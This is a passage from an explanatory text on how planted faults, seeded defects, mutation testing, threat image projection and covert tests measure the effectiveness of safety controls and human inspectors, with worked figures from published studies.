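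Most of the faults that produced no response were probably harmless, for example because the software overwrote the bad value. But results from the first system suggest that some may have been slow to show up. In its memory experiments, 88% of the responses came within 1.6 seconds, while a smaller group took around ten seconds, close to the 12-second cutoff. The engineers didn't have time to find out which silent faults were harmless and which were slow. They recommend repeating such experiments with increasingly long observation periods, up to 30 minutes, and treating any fault that still produces no response as potentially dangerous.

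Silent faults can easily be miscounted as detected. About 30% of the injections into the first system's registers produced no response, yet NRC's results table counts all 5,743 as "effectively detected".

The engineers also wanted to know whether the first system had disconnected its outputs while the slow faults were still undetected, which would have made the delay less dangerous. By an oversight, they hadn't recorded this, and when they noticed, the system had already been dismantled for another organisation to use.

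NRC then put the coverage estimates for the second system into a model of how it could fail. The system has three main processors, and a voter compares their outputs. A processor fault is dangerous only if it gets past both the processor's own checks and the checks at the output stage, while a fault in an output module has to get past only the output checks. If *C*ₚ is the coverage of the processor checks, *C*ₒ is the coverage of the output checks and λ is the failure rate of each module, the rate of unsafe failures from a fully working system is:

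*3λ(1 − C*ₚ*)(1 − C*ₒ*) + 3λ(1 − C*ₒ*)*

The model uses the same λ for processors and output modules, so the second term is much larger when the processor checks are good. When the engineers varied processor coverage from 90% to 100%, the probability of system failure barely changed, but varying output coverage over the same range changed it by more than a factor of 100.

The engineers had injected their faults into the main processors, so they had not directly tested output coverage, the coverage that mattered most. The model uses 99.84% for it, in line with the lower bound they had obtained from faults in the operating system. NRC notes that engineers can use a calculation like this to decide where to inject faults next.

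### When coverage goes up and safety goes down

Even with a simple fault model, testers can't try every fault. A program that runs for one second and uses one megabyte of memory has 8.4 million billion combinations of bit and clock cycle. Schirmeier and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take 266 million years on one processor.

Experimenters can shorten the work by testing a random sample of faults or by grouping faults that must have the same effect. If a program writes a byte in cycle 4 and next reads it in cycle 11, flipping a given bit of that byte has the same effect in any of the seven cycles between them, so one experiment can stand for all seven. Grouping reduced about 150 million possible experiments on a small test program called SYNC2 to 19,553 without losing any information.

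The tester must then count that one result seven times, because data that stays in memory longer is more likely to suffer a bit flip. Without this weighting, SYNC2's coverage appeared to be 54% instead of the correct 87%. Schirmeier and colleagues found signs that at least one published comparison had left the weights out.

Correct weighting still doesn't make coverage a safe way to compare two programs. Schirmeier and colleagues show this with a tiny program that stores the letters "H" and "i" in memory and then sends them out. It runs for eight clock cycles and uses 16 bits, so there are 128 possible single-bit flips. Of these, 48 spoil the output, and the coverage is 62.5%. (They count harmless flips as covered.)

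Adding four instructions that do nothing to the start of the program lengthens it to twelve cycles and raises the number of possible flips to 192, but the same 48 spoil the output. Coverage rises to 75%, and more idle instructions would bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. The program is no safer, because the extra flips happen while there is nothing in memory to damage.

The same thing can happen with real protection. Schirmeier and colleagues compared two test programs with and without a combination of checksums and duplicate data:

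| Program | Coverage | Possible flips that cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| BIN_SEM2, unprotected | 87.97% | 508 billion |
| BIN_SEM2, protected | 99.99% | 315 million |
| SYNC2, unprotected | 87.07% | 85.5 million |
| SYNC2, protected | 98.76% | 502 million |

Coverage improved in both programs, but the number of harmful flips fell about 1,600-fold in BIN_SEM2 and rose nearly sixfold in SYNC2. The protection made SYNC2 run 32 times as long and use almost twice as much memory, so a flip was about 61 times as likely to occur during a run. Each flip was only about a tenth as likely to cause a failure, which wasn't enough to offset the increase in flips.

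What the owner cares about is the chance of failure in a run, which is approximately:

*P(failure) = P(a flip occurs) × P(failure if a flip occurs)*

Coverage describes only the second factor. In the two-unit example, the hardware's failure rate stayed the same, so better coverage meant fewer system failures. Changing a program can alter both factors, so Schirmeier and colleagues recommend comparing the total number of harmful flips, scaled up from the sample if necessary. They list five earlier studies that used coverage for such comparisons, including one of their own, and warn that some of the protection methods may have made programs less reliable.

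The choice of denominator also complicates comparisons between injection techniques. Cho and colleagues reported in 2013 that injecting faults only into memory and registers could give results wrong by a factor of up to 45, compared with a much more detailed simulation of the chip. Schirmeier and colleagues accept that the simpler method may be inaccurate, but suspect that part of the discrepancy arose because the two methods' coverage figures were percentages of different totals. They suggest recalculating the discrepancy from failure counts.

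The paper's own counts cover only one kind of fault, a single flipped bit in main memory. They rest on the assumptions that every bit is equally likely to flip and that the memory holding the program's instructions is immune. The protected SYNC2 is worse than the unprotected version under this fault model, but including processor faults could change the comparison.

### Fault injection in the car industry

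Carmakers use fault injection partly because of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard assigns safety requirements to four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. It lists fault injection among the methods for testing hardware, software and the two together. In general, it recommends the method at the lower levels and highly recommends it at the higher ones. A company needs to justify leaving out a highly recommended method.

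ISO 26262 also sets targets for how well a design handles random hardware faults. At ASIL D, dangerous single faults that no safety mechanism covers should make up at most 1% of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. A designer could meet this target by adding parts whose failures are harmless, much as the idle instructions raised coverage. But the standard also offers an absolute target for ASIL D of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures an hour, and adding harmless parts does not help a design meet it.

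## Whether planted defects resemble real ones

An engineer who flips a bit produces much the same fault as radiation does. Programming mistakes are harder to imitate because they happen when someone misreads the specification, forgets a case or picks the wrong method, and no simple procedure reproduces them. Testers still plant defects in programs, mostly to measure how well a team or a set of tests finds them. That measurement is useful only if the planted defects are about as easy to find as the real ones.

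### Error seeding

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM described error seeding, a way to estimate how many defects are left in a program. Someone adds known defects, and testers then search the program without knowing which defects are planted. (Gerald Weinberg had suggested something similar in 1970, borrowing the idea from radar stations that showed their operators artificial targets.) Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging some fish, putting them back and seeing what share of the next catch has tags.

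If the testers find the same share of the real defects as of the seeded ones, then:

*total real defects = real defects found × defects seeded / seeded defects found*

Suppose someone seeds 20 defects, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 15, or 40 real defects in all, so 10 remain. (The testers also have to remember to take the seeded ones out again.)

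With so few seeded defects, luck matters a lot. Finding 15 out of 20 is consistent with a detection rate from 51% to 91%, so the total could be from 33 to 59. Seeding more defects would narrow that range.

Seeding underestimates the number of remaining defects if the real ones are harder to find than the seeded ones. The testers found 75% of the seeded defects, so if real defects are half as easy to find, they probably found only 37.5% of those. The program would then have had 80 real defects, with 50 remaining instead of the 10 originally estimated. In both cases the testers would have seeded 20 defects and found 15 of them, along with 30 real ones, so they can't tell from these counts which estimate is right. To find out, they would need to compare the planted defects with some real ones.

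### Testing the tests

Most software teams rely on a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. A test suite is a safety control, and a defect in the code is a demand on it. As with a silent smoke alarm, a suite that passes every day can mean either that the code is fine or that the tests can't detect what is wrong with it.

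Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, helps to tell these apart. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a deleted statement. The tool runs the test suite on each mutant, which is "killed" if any test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, which is the suite's coverage of this kind of fault.

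*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, *a* and *b*. If *a* < *b* it returns *a*, and otherwise it returns *b*. The only test checks that the smaller of 1 and 2 is 1. Here are three mutants:

- Changing "<" to ">" makes the function return 2, so the test fails and kills the mutant.
- Deleting the comparison makes the function always return *b*. The test kills this one too, but a test with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 would not, because *b* happens to be the right answer.
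- Changing "<" to "≤" makes a difference only when the numbers are equal, and then either answer is right. No test can kill this mutant.

A mutant that always behaves like the original program is called an equivalent mutant. It isn't a defect, so failing to detect it should not count against the tests, but no program can identify every equivalent mutant. NRC's engineers had a similar problem with the injected faults that produced no response.

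Mutation testing rests on two assumptions, set out in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes are small. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. Researchers have tried to check both of these claims about real defects.

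### Comparisons with real defects

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency. Its developers had corrected 38 real faults during testing and use. Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585 and ran them on the 38 faulty versions and on about a tenth of the program's 11,379 mutants.

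The median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. Seeding Space with mutants would therefore have given a good estimate of the number of real faults.

Even if test suites catch the same share of mutants as of real faults on average, a suite that catches more mutants may not catch more real faults. In 2011, Namin and Kakarla used the same program and the same 38 faults, and found only a weak correlation between the share of mutants a suite caught and the share of real faults. Matching averages are needed to estimate how many defects remain, but choosing between two test suites depends on whether mutants and real faults rank them in the same order.

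Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected a much larger sample for *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 357 real faults from five Java programs totalling 321,000 lines. When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test so that it would have caught the bug. For 73% of the faults, this test also killed at least one mutant that the older tests had missed.

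They also automatically generated about 35,000 test suites. Suites that caught the real fault tended to have higher mutation scores, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, the mutation score predicted real fault detection better than the share of program statements the tests ran.

Adding a test that detects a single real fault hardly changes the mutation score. When the developers' new test ran no code that the older tests hadn't already run, it killed only two extra mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none. The study by Just and colleagues used 230,000 mutants, or about 640 per fault.

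Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, suspected that much of the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection came from the size of the test suites. A larger suite will usually catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two rise together even if the mutants don't resemble the faults. They tested this on 231 faults in Java programs, collected by Just and colleagues, and 68 faults in C programs. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when the suites were the same size.

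Part of this drop may be a side effect of the method. Random suites of the same size probably have similar mutation scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with fault detection. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. The improvement was not significant for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

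They attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. For half of the real faults, at least one mutant behaved almost identically, meaning that nearly the same tests caught both. But only about 1% of mutants were even moderately similar to the real fault. So the tester often plants a good imitation of the real fault, along with a hundred or so poor ones, but can't tell which is which without already knowing the fault.

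*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), a replication using tests written by language models, found a similar split. Among suites of equal size from the same model, mutation score was only weakly correlated with catching real bugs. The correlation was stronger between models, at 0.70 for suites of three tests, but it fell to 0.35 and was not statistically significant when the score was normalised. Mutants may therefore help in choosing a model to write tests, but they are little help in predicting which of its suites will catch a given bug.

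One way around the size problem is to use the same tests and mutants throughout and vary only one property of the tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) does this to study tests that take their expected answer from the code they are checking. A defect in that code changes both sides of the comparison, so the test still passes, and even a crude planted defect can expose this flaw.

### Too easy, too hard or the wrong kind

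Whether a planted defect is too easy depends on which control it is testing. A test suite has to deal with every mistake that programmers make. A control that operates later, such as a database's mechanism for restarting crashed components, only has to handle the bugs that the developers' tests missed. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, therefore argues that planted faults should resemble the ones that escape the development process.

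Many planted defects don't resemble the real ones that escape testing. In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (2010), Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues planted more than 40,000 faults in a database system and ran a real test suite on them. They concluded that 15% of the faults would not realistically have escaped testing. A larger study, *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013), covered three systems in more than 3.8 million experiments. Regression tests, which developers rerun after changing a program, consistently caught up to 72% of the planted faults.

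Planted faults that ordinary testing would have caught can make a control look better than it is. Suppose a tester plants 100 faults to evaluate a restart mechanism, and ordinary testing would have caught 72 of them. The mechanism handles all 72, perhaps because they cause obvious crashes, but only 14 of the other 28. The tester measures 86% coverage, but the mechanism will handle only half of the faults that reach it in real use, because ordinary testing will already have removed faults like the 72.

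The hand-planted faults that Andrews and colleagues studied seem to have been harder to catch than real ones. Besides Space, they tested seven small programs known as the Siemens suite. Ten people had planted the faults in the suite, mostly without knowing of each other's work, and had tried to make them as realistic as possible. On average, a single test case had a 14% chance of catching a real fault in Space but only a 3.5% chance of catching a planted fault in the Siemens programs. Worse tests don't seem to explain the difference, because the Siemens tests caught over 90% of the mutants in nearly all of the seven programs.

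The faults in the Siemens suite were difficult to find at least partly because the team that built it selected them that way, so they are weak evidence that people plant defects that are too hard to find. The team discarded about 38% of the suggested faults because at least 350 test cases caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. The remaining faults were ordinary in form. Just and colleagues point out that the team itself described many of them as simple mutations or missing code.

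A planted defect can also be of the wrong kind. Just and colleagues found that 95 of the 357 real faults they studied had no matching mutants. Better or additional mutation rules could have produced a match for 32 of these, but they could see no suitable rule for the other 63, about 18% of all the faults. In 37 of those 63, the programmer had used a wrong algorithm. A mutation tool makes small changes, such as turning a plus into a minus, so it can't produce a plausible but wrong method of calculating the date of Easter. Others of the 63 involved calling the wrong one of two similar functions, or numbers too large or too small for the computer to handle.

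Hardware fault injectors are worse at imitating real software bugs. When researchers tried to reproduce such bugs with Xception, a tool that corrupts values in a running machine, they couldn't imitate about 44% of them.

Planted defects can also be in the wrong places. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) points out that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults. If real faults cluster in the most complicated code, which is often the hardest to test, an even spread will make the tests look more effective than they are.

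### Defects from language models

A language model can write a plausible wrong algorithm, so it might fill the largest gap that Just and colleagues found, but it may not produce the mistakes that programmers actually make. Machine-learning tools that plant realistic-looking faults assume that a fault that looks real also behaves like a real one. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) examines this assumption, which may not hold. Changing "<" to "≤" did no harm in the function that finds the smaller number, but the same edit in a program that checks payment deadlines could make it accept payments that are a day late.

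*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes how Meta uses language models to generate defects and then write tests that catch them. Realism matters less for generating tests than for measurement, because a test that catches an unrealistic defect wastes a little computing time but doesn't mislead anyone about how many real defects remain. The results of Papadakis and colleagues also suggest that mutants are better for improving a test suite than for evaluating it. However, if the same model writes both the defects and the tests, it may overlook the same kinds of mistake in both.

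When code already contains a bug, a model may also write a test that treats the bug as intended behaviour. The test passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) looks for such tests by planting bugs, called mutants, using rules that make small changes to the code. It cautions that standard rules may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms and data structures. How far its results apply to real bugs therefore depends on how closely the mutants resemble them.

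### Making planted defects more realistic

The most direct way to make planted defects realistic is to plant old bugs. Just and colleagues did this by undoing developers' fixes one at a time. Such defects are certainly of a real kind, but there aren't many of them. The team started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and ended up with 357 faults after discarding those that wouldn't compile, that no test could reproduce, or that they couldn't separate from other changes. The supply may be worse in machine learning. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), Morovati and colleagues could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections.

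Old bugs are also likely to be too easy to catch. The suite usually contains a test for each one by now, which the tester has to remove first. Even then, the collection includes only bugs that somebody found. It leaves out defects that nobody has noticed, just as a clean record leaves out unnoticed misses.

Another remedy is to plant artificial defects and weight the results by how common each kind is in real use. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) used records of software faults from one release of a large IBM operating system to generate a representative set of errors for injection. G-SWFIT, the technique used in the 2010 database study, similarly imitates common kinds of mistakes identified from real faults.

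Weighting needs no new tests, but it does require knowing what share of real defects each kind makes up. The tester averages the detection rates for the different kinds, weighting each rate by that share, as in the example of smoke alarms and closed doors.

Weighting can't correct for kinds of defect that nobody planted. If 18% of real defects are of kinds that the tool can't produce, and a test suite catches 90% of the rest, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 74% to 92%. Weighting by kind also can't correct for planted defects that are the right kind but too easy to catch. Testers can instead filter out those that ordinary tests catch. Natella and colleagues did this in 2010 with selection rules, which reduced the share of unrealistic faults. The 2013 study found that a fault's location affected how representative it was, and used classification algorithms to choose more representative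 faults automatically. But filtering can leave defects that are too hard to catch, as the Siemens suite shows. Andrews and colleagues prefer filtering mutants to filtering hand-made faults, because other researchers can repeat the whole procedure exactly.

A third option is to have someone other than the control's designer plant the defects. The case for this is mostly common sense, since designers tend to think of the faults they have already guarded against and have a stake in the result. There is little evidence that outsiders plant more realistic defects. The Siemens faults came from ten people, but because of the filtering, we can't tell how realistic their original suggestions were. Namin and Kakarla also used faults that graduate students had planted in five Java classes. Detection of these faults correlated with mutation score much more strongly than detection of the real faults in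 Space did, which suggests that the students' faults were more like mutants. Neither study compared outsiders with designers.

Outside planters could check their work by mixing in some restored real bugs. If the testers who found 15 of 20 seeded defects also found 6 of 16 restored bugs, their detection rate for real bugs would be 37.5%, half the rate for seeded defects, and the estimate of real defects would rise from 40 to 80. The planters could then apply the same correction in later rounds that use only seeded defects, as long as the code and the testers don't change much. However, they would need more than 16 restored bugs to rely on it. Finding 6 of 16 is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 15% to 65%, so the program could have as few as 46 real defects or nearly 200.

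## Covert tests of human inspectors

Inspectors who watch for rare dangers get bored, and they may notice when someone is testing them. Both make it harder to use planted targets to measure how well an inspector works on an ordinary day.

SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was an early system that planted targets. The US Air Force built this computer network in the 1950s to collect radar signals and show them to operators looking for hostile aircraft. Gerald Weinberg, who borrowed the idea of planting targets for error seeding, described operators watching a radar screen for eight hours at a stretch, waiting for something as rare as an unidentified aircraft. The system put artificial aircraft on their screens. According to Weinberg, tests had shown that operators needed some artificial events to stay alert. Because the system generated these targets, it could also calculate the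 share that each operator found.

The resulting scores describe operators who regularly see artificial aircraft. They may not hold once someone switches the artificial aircraft off.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection (TIP) tests airport X-ray screeners in much the same way. The software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reacts. Schwaninger and Wales note that the principle is older than airport screening, citing 1964 remarks by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

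Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, at least 60% of them bombs. Each item appeared in four pictures taken from different angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures every year. The software chose the item and its position in the bag at random, and did this for 2.9% of bags. (Airports generally use between 1% and 4%.)

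A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button. If the item was fictitious, the system revealed this, and the screener examined the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff searched the bag or tested it for traces of explosives. When a screener let a fictitious weapon through, the system recorded a miss.

The score is the hit rate, the share of fictitious items that the screener caught. It doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. The airport's system couldn't separate false alarms from the many bags that screeners rightly stopped for other reasons, such as a large bottle of shampoo. Some TIP systems show images of complete bags instead, including harmless ones, which makes it possible to count false alarms.

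How many projected images does it take to judge a screener? Psychologists answer this with reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. Buser and colleagues split each screener's images at random into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. Longer tests are more reliable. If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test *k* times as long will have reliability:

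*kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

A reliability of 0.4 from 50 images, for example, should rise to 0.73 with 200. The formula fitted the airport's data well.

The usual advice is to aim for a reliability of at least 0.7 for rough comparisons, and at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. In the first half-year of the study, it took 93 images per screener to reach 0.7. By the eighth it took 189, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw. The average was 345 per half-year. More images were needed because hit rates had risen and more screeners were near the top of the scale, which left less difference between them to detect. The scores hadn't become less precise. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had earlier found low reliability for cabin baggage, possibly for the same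 reason.

The screeners may have got better at finding weapons, or they may simply have learned the pictures. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell which.

Reliability matters for ranking screeners, but not for estimating how often the checkpoint misses a weapon, because a million images give a very precise average. However, screeners may not find real weapons as often as projected ones. Buser and colleagues checked this with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the same airport's checkpoints in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower hit rate than for projected images.

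Part of the gap may come from projected images that look fake. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. If screeners caught all of those and missed 21% of the rest, the same share as in the covert tests, they would miss 14% of all projected images.

TIP scores helped predict who would pass a covert test. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the item, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85%. The difficulty of the test mattered more. In the tests that the airport rated most complex, the odds of detection were about an eighth of those in the simplest tests. The airport reviewed these ratings after it knew the outcomes, which may exaggerate the effect. A single covert detection rate therefore reflects the difficulty of the test as much as the skill of the screener.

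### The American tests of 2015

Results from American airports in 2015 were much worse. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure came from officials who knew the results, and government officials confirmed it to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*.

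Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told a House committee in November 2015 that his office had finished its report in September. He said the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for the checkpoints, had justifiably classified the results. The public figure is therefore unofficial, though it has more than one source. Taken at face value, it implies a miss probability between 88% and 99% for this kind of attempt.

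The operating history looks excellent by comparison. Between TSA's creation in late 2001 and these tests, nobody is publicly known to have hijacked or destroyed an airliner using a weapon carried through an American checkpoint.

Both can be true if attackers hardly ever try to carry a weapon through. Suppose, using an invented figure, that they try once every 20 years on average, and that every success becomes public. Over 14 years, a checkpoint that misses 96% of them would let through 0.67 attackers on average and have about a 51% chance of a clean record. A checkpoint that misses 5% would have about a 97% chance. A clean record is less than twice as likely with the good checkpoint as with the bad one, so it is weak evidence of which one the country has.

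The clean record does provide some evidence about how often attackers try. By the rule of three, 14 years without a successful attack put a 95% upper bound of three on the expected number of successes. If attackers get through 96% of the time, the expected number of attempts is also at most about three, or one every four or five years. If screeners catch most attackers, there could have been many more attempts.

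A checkpoint that misses nearly everything could still be one reason attempts are rare. An attacker who doesn't know how much it misses may fear getting caught and choose another target or give up. Covert tests can't measure this deterrent effect, and publishing their results might weaken it.

The 96% figure applies to testers who set out to beat the system, and an ordinary attacker might get through less often. The figure also covers the whole checkpoint. 50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing* quotes Roth telling senators that the failures involved technology and TSA's procedures as well as people. Projected images test only how well a screener reads the X-ray, so screeners could have high TIP scores at a checkpoint whose other equipment lets weapons through.

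Covert test results also depend on who runs the test. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that screeners did much better in TSA's own covert tests when TSA staff from the local airport ran them than when outside contractors did. Local staff may have planned easier tests, or screeners may have recognised them.

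A long period without attacks makes bad test results easy to dismiss. Roth told the senators he hoped the days of TSA "simply ignoring" its auditors' findings were ending.

### Why people miss rare targets

Inspectors also become worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. According to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

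People who rarely find targets may miss them because they stop looking sooner, or because they need stronger evidence before reporting one. Needing stronger evidence would also make false alarms less common, which is what experiments tend to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 members of the public and attributed most misses to wandering attention.

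Planting more targets gives a more precise estimate of how often inspectors miss them, but it also makes targets more common, and people miss a smaller share of targets when they are common. Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate when half of the images contained targets was less than a quarter of the rate when 1% did. To plant 50 targets at a frequency of 1%, a tester needs someone to inspect 5,000 images.

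Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, hid their test in real work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with visible cancers and 50 without, one by one, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the hidden test ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a declared test lasting about three hours.

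The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the declared test. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. False alarms rose from 20% in normal work to 27% in the test, though that difference could be due to chance.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the radiologists also knew that the second reading was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, since doctors should try harder when they think a patient is real. The exact cause matters less for judging declared tests, because someone who had only the declared test would have estimated the miss rate at well under half of what it was in the clinic.

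TIP makes fictitious threats fairly common at the X-ray machine, so it could reduce misses of real ones. The evidence that planted targets do this is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory. Adding common targets didn't help people find rare ones. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting extra cases with known answers was no better than having two people screen each case.

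Showing screeners fictitious guns often may also do little to help them find other weapons that they rarely see. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items when their kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If screeners behave like the players, a high TIP score applies only to the kinds of item in the TIP library.

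### Radiologists in tests and at work

Hospitals often test radiologists with a set of old mammograms whose outcomes are known. Comparing the results with the radiologists' clinical work can show whether those who do best on the test also do best at work, and whether radiologists as a group do equally well in both.

Rutter and Taplin (2000) compared how 27 American radiologists performed on a test of 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, with how they performed at work. According to a summary by Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, radiologists who correctly cleared more healthy women in the test also tended to do so at work, with a correlation of 0.41. There was no evidence of a correlation for the share of cancers found, but the 95% interval ran from −0.27 to 0.59, so a moderately strong link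 was still possible.

Miglioretti and colleagues repeated the comparison with 83 radiologists and five different test sets. The correlation for finding cancers was 0.46 when the sets contained 15 cancers that were hard to see, and close to zero when they contained 30. This fits with the work on rare targets, although even 15 cancers in 109 cases is a far higher rate than a radiologist sees in ordinary screening.

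Luck probably hides part of any real link between test scores and clinical performance. The radiologists in this study averaged only 26 clinical cancers each over three years, enough to measure a detection rate of 87% only to within about 13 percentage points. The correlation between two noisy scores is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the test and the clinical record each had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation would be only 0.5 even if each radiologist's skill was the same in both settings. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence against the test, because the operating history may be as unreliable as the test.

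Studies disagree about whether radiologists perform better overall in the clinic or in the laboratory. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms that they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others. The radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and differed less from one another in the clinic.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that radiologists in both of these earlier studies had an unfair advantage in the clinic. Gur and colleagues' radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only there, and Rutter and Taplin's had extra images there. Soh and colleagues gave each of ten Australian readers 200 of their own old cases and kept the information in the test as similar as they could to what the readers had in the clinic. When readers also had each woman's earlier mammograms,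 their test decisions agreed with their clinical ones almost as well as two readings of the same test agreed with each other (0.72 or 0.73 against 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their performance was, if anything, higher in the test than in the clinic.

The choice of cases may explain some of that increase. Soh and colleagues aimed to include ten cancers that each reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed, which sets the clinical detection rate at 50%. A reader who normally finds more than half of such cancers should do better the second time, even without being more careful. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the cases first and then measuring both rates.

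A declared test can overstate inspectors' performance because targets are common and inspectors know they are being tested. It can also understate their performance by leaving out information they use at work.

### Disguised samples

Laboratories that analyse blood, drugs or fingerprints regularly receive test samples with known answers. In declared proficiency testing, the analysts know which samples are tests, so they can take extra care or repeat the analysis. Blind proficiency testing disguises the samples as ordinary work, and can also reveal mistakes outside the analysis, such as a mislabelled tube or a report that goes to the wrong case.

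To disguise their planted mammograms, Evans and colleagues had to invent names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and attach suitable medical histories. They also had to keep the results out of the official records. The invented dates of birth kept each woman's true year, presumably because a 70-year-old's mammogram would look odd in a 45-year-old's record. They called the process challenging, but thought that a hospital could make it routine.

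The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas routinely runs covert tests of the analysts who examine crime evidence. Its quality staff prepare evidence with a known answer, invent a case to go with it and submit it through the usual channels. The laboratory also runs the declared tests it needs for accreditation. Analysts know that the covert programme exists, but they have reported spotting only a small share of the planted cases.

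The share matters because it limits how far recognition can distort the result. If analysts get every recognised sample right and treat the others normally, then:

*measured miss rate = true miss rate × (1 − share recognised)*

If inspectors normally miss 20% of samples, recognising one in twenty as a test lowers the measured miss rate only to 19%, while recognising half lowers it to 10%. This assumes that inspectors catch every sample they recognise, and that those samples are otherwise no easier or harder to detect than the rest. In a declared test, inspectors know that every sample is a test, so the measured rate may be almost useless for estimating how often they miss things when they aren't taking special care.

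The share that people report is a minimum, since an analyst may suspect a sample without telling anyone. None of the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study reported recognising a planted case during normal work, but they had all agreed to take part in a study and could have had suspicions. A tester could check by asking people to mark the cases they think are planted, and mixing in some real ones to see how often they guess wrong. (The same check would be useful for AI models.)

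People can also mistake a real danger for a test. A screener who has seen hundreds of fictitious guns and never a real one may assume the next gun is fictitious too. With TIP, pressing the button should show whether it is, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly take the message that there is no fictitious item to mean that the bag is safe. Partly for this reason, they recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, because these tests make screeners expect that there might really be something in the bag.

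## Testing standby equipment and causing failures in service

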